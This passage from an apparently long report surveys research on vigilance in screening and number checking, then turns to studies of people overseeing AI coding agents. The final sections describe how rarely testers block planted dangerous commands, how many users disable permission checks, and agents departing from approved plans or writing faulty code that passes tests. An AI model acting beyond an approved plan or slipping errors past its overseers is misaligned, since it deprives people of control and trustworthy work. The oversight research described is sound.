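| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The radiologists could tell cancers from healthy tissue almost as well at the 300th case as at the 10th, but they came to want more evidence before flagging a case. They also sped up, from a median of 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 at the 150th, though the researchers estimated that faster reading explained only 17% of the fall in correctly flagged cancers.

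Those hit rates are all too high, because the researchers knew of a missed cancer only if the other radiologist had flagged it. Between the 10th and the 200th case, the number of cancers flagged fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per thousand readings, but known misses rose only from 0.60 to 0.69, which could be chance. Most of the drop in flagged cancers is therefore unexplained. Perhaps fewer women late in the batches had cancer. The two radiologists may also have missed the same cancers, because both usually read the cases in the order the women had been screened.

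The English and Norwegian teams differ more in their conclusions than in their results. Flagged cancers fell by about 10% over 190 cases in Norway, and the best estimate for England is a fall of about 8% over 200. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers became stricter in both countries. They suggest that fewer additional cancers were missed in England than in Norway as a result, because English readers may have been recalling women with such slight signs that they could become stricter without missing many more cancers. They acknowledge that the two countries also differ in the women's risk and in how often they are screened.

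Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 to 70 women. European guidelines from 2006 implied a limit of about 120, based mainly on expert opinion. The Norwegian data don't support either number as a cutoff, because the model assumed a steady trend and could not have detected a sudden drop in performance. The figure of 60 comes largely from dividing a length of time from laboratory studies of vigilance by the usual reading time.

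### Test sets with many abnormal cases

Larger changes appear in tests that researchers assemble so that a third or more of the cases are abnormal. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) re-examined six such studies, two of which they combined, in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*. The table gives the change over the session in percentage points. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

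| Task | Cases in a session | Abnormal cases | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, UK | 27 | 41% | +15* | −8* |
| Mammograms, US | 50 | 76% | −7 | −7 |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | 50% | −1 | −27* |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | 50% | −8* | −5 |
| Chest CT scans | 100 | 50% | −41* | −3 |

The sessions differ in more than length, so these results don't establish that people warm up for 30 cases and tire by 100, though the paper mentions that possibility. In the CT study, the software scrolled through each scan at a fixed speed, so readers could not slow down at a doubtful spot. That task was the least self-paced of the five and had by far the largest fall in hits. Readers in all five studies also knew that no patient depended on their answers. And someone who has learned to expect disease in one case out of a hundred may need a while to adjust to a set in which half the cases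 are abnormal.

Something similar may apply to training. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that, in a course on reading a short form of breast MRI, readers' agreement with the true result tended to worsen when they read more than 50 scans in a batch. Each scan contains more images than a mammogram, so 50 scans take longer to read than 50 mammograms.

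### Planted threats at airports

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so airports need another way to check whether they would notice one. Many use threat image projection, which inserts an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for between 1% and 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious, and the system then shows whether it had inserted a threat. It also alerts screeners when they have missed one.

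Employers can use planted threats to measure each screener's hit rate. Planted threats also give screeners immediate feedback and make threats less rare, both of which helped in the laboratory. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

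This works only if a planted threat looks like a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners judge 600 of these images from their own airport and, after correcting for how the images were sampled, found something wrong with 34%. In some, a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay in plain view on a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The problem affected 65% of images in which the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes will have a hit rate that overstates how well they detect real threats.

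Wrong totals planted among extracted invoices would likewise have to resemble the software's real mistakes, and someone would have to remove them before payment. Airport staff screen a bag again after a planted threat has appeared in it.

Planted threats provide little information about false alarms. Airports usually record how many bags screeners send for a search, but not how many of those bags were harmless. This makes it hard to tell whether a falling hit rate comes from lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion for flagging a bag.

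### Twenty minutes or sixty

European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, after which screeners take a break or change tasks. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report that the limit probably came from vigilance research rather than studies of baggage screening. With permission from the aviation authorities, they let 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The study lasted 18 weeks and covered 436,512 images. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the passengers.

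The long group caught 85.5% of the planted threats and the short group 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when bags came at a low or average rate but fell when they came fast, as they did for about 15% of images. Screeners also became quicker and sent fewer bags for a search as the session went on. Buser and colleagues report that Meuter and Lacherez had earlier found a similar pattern at another airport. When screeners there handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, but it did not fall at a slower pace.

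Buser and colleagues argue that neither boredom nor a depleted mental resource explains this well. Boredom should do the most harm when there is little to look at, and people who have run out of a resource should not get faster. They favour a theory in which people spend less time on each image to save effort, and have more reason to do so under pressure. Some screeners may instead have been rushing for another reason. The researchers measured pressure by the number of images a screener handled per minute, so they would have recorded anyone who rushed as having a high load.

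The comparison is a less severe test of 60-minute sessions than it seems, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and the average session lasted 35 minutes. In a survey afterwards, screeners said that screening became difficult after an average of 39 minutes and that the ideal session would last an average of about 32. The authors recommend considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes, which seems a fair reading of the data.

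A larger set of records shows a small decline in the hit rate even within the 20 minutes. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 decisions on planted threats by 1,482 screeners at a European airport. The hit rate fell faster under a heavy load. As a session went on, screeners still took about as long to find a threat, but they gave up sooner when they missed one. This is consistent with Buser and colleagues, whose overall estimate also pointed downwards but was too uncertain to count as a decline.

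Screeners in that study missed 13.07% of planted threats when they worked beside the queue, with its noise and impatient passengers, and 8.7% fewer in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. But the quiet room did not slow the decline during a session, and differences between individual screeners were much larger than the effects of room, time and load.

### What a break does

Screeners at that airport alternate between watching the X-ray screen and searching passengers by hand or helping them unload their belongings, returning to the screen several times in a shift. Such rotation is common at checkpoints. Because almost everyone rotates, the records can't show how screeners would do without it.

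Experiments with scheduled breaks have found little benefit to performance. In *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (2019), Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners inspect X-ray images for an hour in a simulation, and those who took breaks performed no better than those who did not. A later paper from the same laboratory reported more distress among people who worked without a break. Chavaillaz and colleagues compared ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks and breaks whenever participants wished among beginners, and found no difference in performance.

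All these sessions lasted only an hour, so they do not show that people can do without rest. They do suggest that the exact schedule matters less than laboratory work implied. In the field study by Buser and colleagues, the screeners with longer sessions reported more engagement with the work and no more distress. They could decide when to stop, which may have helped, but they also knew that researchers were interested in them.

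### Errors late in a long shift

A radiologist who has just had a 20-minute break may still be in the tenth hour of a shift. Backmann and colleagues mention earlier work in which breast radiologists' hit rate and false-alarm rate both fell over the day. For other kinds of scan, the most quoted figures come from *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* (Hanna and colleagues, 2018), which covers 2,922,377 readings at a US company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Other radiologists later found 4,294 major errors in those readings, or 0.15%.

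Major errors occurred an average of 8.97 hours into the shift, and errors were most frequent between the 10th and 12th hours. These counts show a growing risk only if radiologists read about as many scans early in the shift as late. They also don't show the cause. Health Imaging notes that the company probably handled more overnight and urgent scans than most hospitals, so the later hours of a shift may have fallen in the middle of the night.

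The figures on workload are even harder to interpret than they look. Shifts with a major error had 119 examinations on average, compared with 68 for all shifts. But a shift with twice as many examinations has twice as many chances of an error. If the risk per examination were the same on every shift, the average for shifts with an error would be the ordinary mean plus the variance divided by the mean:

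67.60 + 60.24² / 67.60 ≈ 121

Hanna and colleagues report a standard deviation of 60.24 for shift volume. The observed 119 is almost exactly what this predicts, so these averages are not evidence that radiologists read each scan less accurately on busy shifts.

A few studies report error rates per examination. At one US academic hospital, specialists in brain and spine imaging made 1.59 errors per thousand examinations on shifts of up to 26 examinations and 2.58 on busier ones. The researchers chose the cut-off that separated the groups best, which exaggerates the difference somewhat. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours. Major errors appeared in 2% of the reports from the last two hours and 1% of earlier ones. This is the clearest sign of fatigue in these records, although the group was small and the last two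 hours may have brought harder cases.

Radiologists' records show only small differences between day and night work. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites major error rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT, and of 0.15% and 0.23% for MRI and scans of blood vessels. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* reports slightly fewer corrections to emergency reports at night than by day at one hospital. Radiologists there wrote 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, had 24 hours off before a night shift and could not work more than 12 hours in a row.

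### Cervical slides that a machine has searched first

The mammography records come from readers working before AI was common in screening, and the baggage screeners searched each image themselves. Cytologists, who examine cervical samples for precancerous cells, have long worked with machines that select what they look at. An automated imager scans the whole slide and shows the cytologist the places most likely to contain abnormal cells, 22 of them in one widely used system. If those look normal, she can report the slide as normal without viewing the rest, but if anything looks doubtful, she examines the whole slide.

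She can therefore miss abnormal cells in the areas the imager shows her, or never see them because the imager selected other areas. Rest and good lighting help only with the first kind of miss.

Regulators have dealt with fatigue in this job mainly by limiting workloads and requiring breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention that rules for cervical screening in England called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes. US federal regulations limit one person to examining 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, and laboratories may not treat that maximum as a target.

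US rules count a slide toward the daily limit as half if the cytologist views only the places an imaging machine selected, and as one if she reviews the whole slide by hand. If she does the first and then the second, it counts as one and a half. A cytologist who never needed a full review could report 200 slides in a day. If one slide in five needs a full review, the average slide counts as 0.7 and the limit is about 142 slides.

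Many cytologists think this is too many. In studies of screening with imagers, accuracy fell as people took on more slides per day, and the American Society of Cytopathology has recommended that a laboratory's average not exceed 70. More slides per day also means less time for each, so the fall in accuracy may reflect haste as much as tiredness, as with baggage.

An employer who sets a quota for AI review also has to decide what to count. A clerk who checks only the figures the software has marked as doubtful can get through far more invoices than one who checks them all, but still signs off every figure on the page.

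## Experiments on reading and checking numbers

A clerk who signs off a page of figures has to read each one correctly, but people misread numbers even when they are rested and in no hurry. Wrong digits are harder to notice than most misspellings because almost any row of digits is a possible number.

### How people misread numbers

To check an extracted amount, the clerk has to find the right field, recognise the digits, keep them in order, work out how large the number is, attach a unit and compare the result with the invoice. He can make a mistake at any step.

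A clerk may mistake one digit for another. A seven-segment display, like a calculator's, builds each digit from up to seven bars. An 8 without its middle bar is a 0, and a 7 without its top bar is a 1. Faint scans cause similar confusion even on good screens, and they can mislead both the software and the clerk. If both read the same smudged 8 as a 0, their figures will match and the clerk's check will miss the error.

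He may also swap two digits, most easily when he carries a number in his head from one window to another. Swapping neighbouring digits a and b changes a number by a multiple of nine, because (10a + b) − (10b + a) = 9(a − b). For instance, 12,450 and 12,540 differ by 90. Moving the decimal point one place also changes a number by a multiple of nine, because 10x − x = 9x. If a total is out by a multiple of nine, these two mistakes are worth looking for first, although about one in nine other mistakes will also give a multiple of nine by chance.

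A row of five zeros looks much like a row of six, and a reader who overlooks the decimal point in 1.0 sees 10. Both mistakes change the amount by a factor of ten. Sometimes a reader gets every digit right and still gets the amount wrong, by comparing the total with the subtotal printed above it or missing a note that the figures are in thousands. A German invoice may show 12.450 for twelve thousand four hundred and fifty, which an English reader could take for a little over twelve.

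Finally, people partly see what they expect. In a 1943 experiment, people could read common first names from distances at which they could not read surnames. Wiseman, in *Designing for Numerical Transcription Typing*, found that people copy familiar numbers faster than unfamiliar ones, and suggests that memory holds the familiar ones more strongly. A clerk who has approved a rent of 1,200.00 for eleven months might therefore misread 12,000.00 as 1,200.00 in the twelfth, though Wiseman's experiments did not test this.

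All these are reading errors. An entry error occurs when someone has the right number in mind but presses the wrong key, or when the device mishandles the keystrokes. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects figures can make only reading errors, but one who corrects figures can make both. Many experiments can't separate the two because a wrong number looks the same in the results either way.

### Grether's altimeters

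Much of the early research on misread numbers was about aircraft altimeters, because a pilot who misreads his height by a thousand feet may fly into a hill. The usual altimeter of the 1940s had three pointers on one dial, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet, and the pilot had to combine their readings into one number. When American pilots described their mistakes in reading instruments, the most common was misreading a dial with several pointers.

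*Instrument Reading* (Grether, 1981), a reprint of Grether's 1949 altimeter study, describes an earlier experiment in which Air Force pilots read clocks and wrote down the time. Even with the best clock designs, this took them about five seconds, and about 7% of their readings on the better clocks were wrong.

In the altimeter study, Grether gave 97 Air Force pilots and 79 male students without flying experience a printed test with drawings of nine designs and asked them to write down the altitudes. They read plain digits fastest and most accurately. The next best designs were a single pointer with a counter (a row of digits on turning drums) and a moving tape.

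With the three-pointer dial, some people swapped digits and read 16,080 as 10,680. Pilots did this in 4.0% of cases and students in 5.5%. Others left out a pointer and read 10,700 as 700, which pilots did in 0.5% of cases and students in 2.5%. Grether sorted the errors into seven kinds, and the students' percentages add up to about 26. If these are shares of all readings, as seems likely, the students misread about one altitude in four.

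Experience substantially reduced only two of the seven kinds of error. Across the nine designs, the pilots' average times correlated with the students' at 0.99 and their error scores at 0.93, so a design that was hard for beginners was also hard for pilots. This suggests that training may not make up for a confusing review screen, although an altimeter with three pointers is much harder to read than a printed amount.

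In *Design of Instrument Dials for Ease of Reading* (1948), Grether argued that better visibility would not remove most serious errors, and that designers should simplify what the reader has to work out between seeing an instrument and acting on it. He also suggested that each separate step needed to reach the value makes mistakes more likely. An extracted figure is already in digits, so it avoids most of these steps, but some return if the clerk has to find the currency in a menu and a multiplier in the column heading.

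Later altimeter studies also found large differences between displays. Elam, Matheny and Schum, in *Altimeter Display Study. Part III*, summarise five tests of five designs, in which a single tape with a pointer generally did best on errors and response time. White (1978), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Readability of Two Digital Altimeters*, had twelve men with flying experience read both instruments while steering a simulated aircraft. They averaged 2.96 seconds with one and 3.88 with the other, a statistically significant difference. They made two errors in 60 readings with the faster instrument and nine in 60 with the slower one, but this difference was not significant.

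On the altimeter that took longer to read, the thousands digit was on a drum that turned continuously, so two digits were usually visible in the window. The other altimeter had a larger display and a counter that showed the whole altitude, with a comma after the thousands. White thought the comma made the number easier to read, but the instruments differed in so many ways that his experiment can't show how much the comma helped.

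### Segmented digits and decimal points

Early electronic displays made digits from a few bars or dots. Wendt, Weckerle and Orth, in *Legibility of Numerals Displayed in a 4 x 7 Dot Matrix*, briefly flashed digits to observers, some in conventional shapes and some in shapes designed for the purpose. They counted the errors and found that suitable design improved legibility. Brief flashes make such differences easier to measure, but they exaggerate the difficulty for a clerk, who can look at a digit for as long as he likes.

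The decimal point is a bigger weakness of these displays. Thimbleby and Cairns (2010), in *Reducing number entry errors*, point out that 35 and 3.5 look almost the same on a standard seven-segment display, because the digits are spaced the same with or without a point between them. The point is small and sits on the baseline, where the edge of the casing can hide it from someone looking at an angle. They recommend avoiding such displays wherever a misread number could be dangerous.

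A low-resolution scan can have this defect, though a modern screen doesn't. If the decimal point on an invoice has faded, the clerk can't recover it by looking harder at the digits and has to infer its position from the spacing, the other amounts on the page or what such an invoice usually comes to.

### Out-by-ten errors, measured and modelled

Thimbleby and Cairns give a general definition of errors of size. If i is the intended number and a is the number that someone finally acts on, there is an out-by-r error when i/a or a/i is at least r. If the software extracts an invoice amount of 12,450 as 124,500, a/i is 10. If the amount is read as 12,540 instead, the ratio is only 1.007, but the error may still matter to the supplier.

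Thimbleby and Cairns cite a hospital study by Lesar suggesting that tenfold errors in drug doses occur in 1% of admissions, and that 45% of these errors have serious or severe outcomes. Lesar's figures come from pharmacy computers and do not measure how often someone misreads a correctly displayed dose.

Thimbleby and Cairns's own results come from a model of entry errors, with no human participants. They asked how many out-by-ten errors a device could prevent by refusing badly formed numbers. If someone keys 1.2.3, one hospital pump they examined treats this as 1.3, a pocket calculator treats it as 1.23, and a search engine multiplies the digits and returns 6. They proposed that the device instead beep and ask for a correction.

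They took every number from 0.01 to 99.99 in steps of 0.01 and calculated which of the possible keying slips would cause an out-by-ten error and which of those the device would block. The share blocked depended mostly on how often a slip ended the entry early compared with how often it inserted a wrong digit or point. Over the range they thought realistic, blocking stopped between 33% and 55% of out-by-ten errors. Two other methods of calculation gave similar results, so they say that better design could roughly halve such errors.

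The estimate is plausible for hospital pumps, but it depends on assumptions about which keys people hit by mistake and which numbers they enter. The model treats all numbers as equally common, whereas Wiseman found from hospital device records that some recur far more often than others. Thimbleby and Cairns also acknowledge that nobody had tested the design in use, and that people might respond to a beep by adding digits until the device accepts the number.

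The 33% to 55% range cannot be applied to AI review because most wrong figures in an extracted table are well formed. A program that checks only the form of a number would accept 124,500 even if the correct figure were 12,450.

Checking the form is more useful against errors that the eye cannot see. In one of Thimbleby and Cairns's examples, two columns of figures in Excel look the same except that one contains "3.1." with a stray full stop. Excel treats that entry as text and leaves it out of the sum without warning, so the total is 64.9 instead of 68.0. Thimbleby and Cairns (2017), in *Interactive numerals*, found that Excel's sum function also counts "5.5 kg" as zero. A clerk who compares every line with its source could find each one right and still approve a wrong total.

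### Checking by eye and typing twice

People who enter research data by hand often check it by comparing the screen with the original sheets. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) tested how well this works. They randomly assigned 195 students to three methods, trained them, and had each student enter 30 sheets containing six types of data. One group entered everything once. Another entered it once and then checked it by eye against the paper. The third entered everything twice, and the computer flagged mismatches and values outside the permitted range.

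Those who checked by eye had 2,958% more errors than those who entered the data twice, or about 31 times as many. They did not do significantly better than the students who did no checking at all. Because of the remaining errors, two thirds of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing. Some of these values were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

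Hensley, Grob and Barchard (2011), in *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking*, also randomly assigned people to three ways of checking data. Visual checking left 14 times as many errors as the other methods. Reading aloud worked much better than checking silently, perhaps because a person who has to say each digit cannot skim.

This result is worrying for reviewers who compare AI-extracted figures with a source by eye, because they do almost exactly what the visual checkers did. But the ratios of 31 and 14 don't show what share of errors a reviewer would miss, because a ratio can be large when the better method leaves hardly any errors. The participants in Barchard and Pace's experiment were also checking their own entries, which they might have remembered or trusted too much, and they had less reason to care than someone who signs off on a payment. A clerk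 checking the software's entries didn't type them and so can't remember them, but may trust them for other reasons.

Double entry works because the computer compares the two entries, which people do badly and computers do almost perfectly. In AI review, a clerk could type the total from the invoice before seeing the software's figure, and the computer could then compare the two. Suppose the software and the clerk each get one total in 100 wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be wrong on about one invoice in 10,000, and the computer will still flag that invoice unless the two wrong totals are the same. It will flag about two invoices in 100, half of them because of the clerk's mistakes.

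But mistakes are not always independent. Typing a figure twice protects well against pressing the wrong key, but someone who misreads a smudged 8 as a 0 may do so both times, and the software may misread it the same way. Double entry also uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for a few important figures, such as the total and the account number.

### Design features that failed to help

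Soboczenski (2014), in *The Effect of Interface Elements on Transcription Tasks to Reduce Number-Entry Errors*, tested several keypad and display features that some researchers had proposed to reduce errors. In three experiments, people copied numbers into a simulated medical device. None of the experiments produced the predicted fall in errors.

Errors were rare in all three, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. If people make one error in 100 entries, a feature that halves the rate prevents only one error in 200, and it takes a very large experiment to distinguish that from chance. Soboczenski also thought the basic interface might already have been too good to leave much room for improvement. The results are a reason not to present any design rule as proven, but they do not show that design is unimportant. Grether found large differences between altimeters partly because some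 of his designs were so hard to read.

In seven further experiments, Soboczenski made the text or numbers that people had to copy harder to see. The idea came from research on memory, in which people sometimes remember information better when it is less legible. People made significantly fewer copying errors, even with distracting noise, possibly because they slowed down and read each digit instead of glancing at the whole number. Changing the display on which they entered the number did not produce this benefit.

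These experiments don't justify blurring invoices. The numbers in them were still readable, but blurring a scan that is already poor may make its numbers ambiguous. Copying also differs from comparing, because copying a number requires taking in every digit, while a clerk comparing two numbers can click "approve" after reading half the digits. Asking the clerk to type the amount or read it aloud would slow him down without making the digits harder to read.

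### Whether misreading grows over hours

As a session goes on, people require stronger evidence before they report a rare signal, and screening readers speed up. There is little direct evidence on whether they also misread more digits.

In the best-known studies of prolonged instrument reading, the Cambridge Cockpit studies of the 1940s, psychologists had RAF pilots fly a mock Spitfire cockpit by its instruments for long periods. Bartlett described the results in *Fatigue Following Highly Skilled Work* (1943). As the pilots tired, they let the needles stray further before correcting them, and they began to neglect instruments outside the main group, such as the fuel gauge. They often didn't notice that their standards had slipped.

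This could mean that tired reviewers will tolerate larger discrepancies and forget the fields at the edge of the screen, such as the currency or the date. But the studies can't show whether tired pilots misread more numbers, because the pilots were steering as well as reading dials. A pilot who let the aircraft drift might have misread the altimeter, not looked at it, or read it correctly and decided that the error was too small to matter.

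In *Effects of prolonged work on data entry speed and accuracy*, Healy, Kole and colleagues (2004) studied a task closer to office work, in which people typed four-digit numbers that appeared on a screen. In the first of two experiments, people became faster over time but less accurate. In the second, the researchers timed the keystrokes separately. The time before the first digit, which people spend mostly on reading the number and preparing to type it, fell during the first half of the session and rose during the second. The time to press the final key, which requires almost no thought, kept falling. Accuracy was lower in the second half than in the first.

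Practice was therefore making people type faster, while fatigue or boredom seems to have slowed their reading. An employer who measures only output per hour could mistake the faster typing for a sign that people are still fresh. The experiments also give some reason to suspect that reading becomes less accurate, but their accuracy figures combine misread digits with wrong keystrokes. Most reviewers type far less than data-entry workers, and only the misread digits would affect someone who approves or rejects.

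In the air traffic control experiment by Thackray and colleagues, people missed almost nothing in two hours. This suggests the opposite, but nobody in the experiment had to compare numbers digit by digit with a source. People did lose sensitivity in some laboratory tasks with symbols, which is also suggestive, but those symbols usually appeared only briefly.

None of these experiments compared how often people misread clearly displayed amounts in the first and fourth hours of self-paced checking. Reviewers will probably compare fewer digits as they speed up, but it is less clear whether they will misread more of the digits they do look at. An employer could find out by planting altered figures at random positions in the session and recording which ones reviewers caught.

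### Rules for displaying numbers

Most advice on displaying numbers comes from medicine, where confusing 1 mg with 10 mg can kill a patient. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation, publishes a list of dose notations that people have misread. The table combines some of the institute's rules, as Thimbleby and Cairns reproduce them, with others that follow from the experiments.

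| Rule | Mistake it should prevent | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Make the decimal point large, and put a zero before it when the number is less than one | Reading .5 as 5 | Known misreadings of doses; Thimbleby and Cairns did not test it on people |
| Leave out trailing zeros in doses that are whole numbers | Reading 1.0 as 10 | Known misreadings of doses |
| Group digits in threes | Reading 100000 as 10,000 or 1,000,000 | Known misreadings of doses; White favoured a comma but did not test it separately |
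| Put the unit and any multiplier beside the number | Reading 12,450 thousand as 12,450 | An inference from Grether's work on extra steps |
| Mark values outside a plausible range | Accepting an out-by-ten error | Double entry with range checks did well, but the experiment did not separate the two |
| Put the source beside the output | Forgetting or swapping digits between windows | Laboratory work on comparisons from memory; visual checking still left many errors |

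The rule on trailing zeros needs care outside medicine. Amounts of money normally have two decimal places, and a reader who sees 12,450 among amounts such as 12,450.75 may wonder whether something is missing. If every amount in a column has two decimals and the points line up, a missing point should stand out. The comma also helps, because 12,450.00 without its point becomes 12,45000, which does not look like an ordinary number. Mixing the two formats is probably worse than using either one throughout.

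Commas can also cause errors on documents from countries that use them as decimal points. Thimbleby and Cairns note that the International System of Units avoids this ambiguity by grouping digits with a space. A screen should show all extracted amounts in one format and keep an image of the original visible, so that the clerk can check whether the software converted each amount correctly.

Units can also be misleading. A lower-case l for litre looks like the digit 1, so the medical guidance advises against it. Electronics engineers sometimes write 4k7 for 4.7 thousand, putting a letter in place of a decimal point that a reader might miss. That convention would confuse most people in an accounts department, but "12.45 million" serves the same purpose and is easier to read than 12450000.

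A plausible range can catch a large error that the clerk misses, if whoever set the range got it right. If the range is too narrow, it produces so many warnings that the clerk may stop reading them, and if it is too wide, it lets a tenfold error through. Wiseman explored using knowledge of the numbers that hospital staff commonly enter to check for unusual ones. Neither method can catch a mistake that produces an ordinary amount, such as 1,500 instead of 1,200.

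Graphs can help the clerk judge what is ordinary, but they are poor for checking exact amounts. In one experiment from the 1940s, people solved 11.3 problems a minute with a table and 5.5 with a graph when the value they needed was printed in the table. When they had to estimate a value between entries in two directions, they solved 0.8 a minute with the table and 3.8 with the graph. A small chart of a supplier's past invoices could therefore sit beside the exact amount, but should not replace it.

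Putting the source beside the output is sensible, but the students who checked by eye also had the source and still left many errors. Placing an image of the printed amount directly above the extracted one would at least save the clerk from searching for it. Thimbleby and Cairns suggest that a device could speak a number aloud, including the words "no decimal point" where there is none. A clerk who looked at the invoice while the software read out its figure might get some of the benefit that Hensley and colleagues found in reading aloud, though nobody in these experiments tried this with AI output.

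### An invoice shown badly and well

Suppose again that an invoice comes to 12,450.00 euros and the software extracts 124,500. The table compares two ways of presenting the amount to the clerk.

| | Shown badly | Shown well |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Amount | Total including tax |
| Extracted figure | 124500.0 | 124,500.00 EUR |
| Original | Invoice opens in another window | Image of the printed total, 12,450.00 EUR, directly above |
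| Usual range for this supplier | Not shown | 9,000 to 16,000 EUR, with a warning |
| Sum of the invoice lines | Not shown | 12,450.00 EUR, a difference of 112,050.00 EUR |

On the bad screen, the clerk has to count the digits, guess whether "amount" includes tax, open the invoice, find the right total and remember it. If he overlooks the decimal point, he reads 1,245,000, which is a different error. On the good screen, the comma sits in a different place in each of the two figures, and the range and the sum each show that something is wrong even if he reads neither figure carefully.

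If the software had extracted 12,540.00, the amount would fall within the usual range and trigger no warning. The two figures would also look much more alike. But the sum of the lines would differ from the total by 90.00, a multiple of nine, which would give the clerk a reason to look for swapped digits. This works only if the software has read the lines correctly. If it has also misread a line by 90.00, the sum and the total will agree, and the clerk will have to find the mistake by comparing digits. For large payments, an employer could hide the extracted total until the clerk has typed the total from the image, so that the computer can compare the two.

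## Studies of people checking AI output

### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

Before Anthropic made automated checking the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it tested how well people check the agent's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

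143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It let through six that testers had blocked.

Most of the misses had little to do with session length. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved more than 870. The testers did badly from the start, much as people do when searching for rare targets in laboratory studies.

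The decline is less certain than the low average, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers who met the command after 50 or more prompts. If every tester was in either the 17% group or the 5% group, the 5% group had about 300 people. But it could be much smaller if there was also a group in between. If it had 40 testers, for example, 5% would be two people.

Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the command at random. If the vendor didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it earlier. People who approve every prompt without reading it get through 50 prompts sooner, so the late group may have included more of them, and they might have approved the dangerous command at any point. The late group may also have had tasks that needed more commands. Since Anthropic counted prompts rather than minutes, the figures don't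 show how long anyone had been working.

Even if the decline is real, its cause is unclear without the false-alarm rate, which is how often testers rejected harmless prompts. Suppose this rate was 3% at first, the same as the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts of any kind. If it later fell to about 0.5%, testers had become more reluctant to block prompts but were no less sensitive. If it stayed at 3%, their sensitivity had dropped from a d′ of 0.93 to 0.24. If they were reading only three prompts for every ten they had read before, the rate would have fallen to about 0.9%. The false-alarm rate would at least show whether sensitivity had fallen.

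Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to show that the automated check was safer than manual approval, so the comparison needs an independent repeat. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose database is at risk has more reason to read a command, though he is probably busier and isn't expecting an evaluation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It conceded in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully, though the experiment suggests that few people do.

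### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic's usage records come from people working on their own projects. These users reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

When an agent requests permission to run a command, the user usually wants the work to continue. To answer well, he has to work out what the command would do to files and accounts that may not be on the screen. When the agent presents a plan, the user has to judge whether it has understood the job, which he knows better than anyone. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, because the work hasn't started.

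Users may also reject more plans because more plans are unsatisfactory. A safe plan can still differ from what the user had in mind, so the 39% doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous one. It does make it hard to blame the 3% entirely on laziness or general trust in the agent, because people will object when they can see a problem. A prompt that said "this gives the agent full control of your cloud account" might therefore work better than one that shows only the command, although Anthropic did not test this.

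But approving an agent's plan can't replace checking its commands, because the agent may depart from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. In the billing case described earlier, a plan to set up read-only access would have looked fine, but the mistake was in the role the agent then tried to use.

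Many users have stopped answering approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that pre-approves some shell commands, and almost all of these rules let the agent run practically anything. Employers who rely on approval prompts should find out how many of their staff still see them.

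Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks. This difference is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose which mode to work in and a language model graded the harm.

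### Faulty code that passes its tests

Some errors look like correct work, so they are harder to notice than a command to delete a database. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with an error that made the supplied tests fail, and one with an error that the tests did not catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent.

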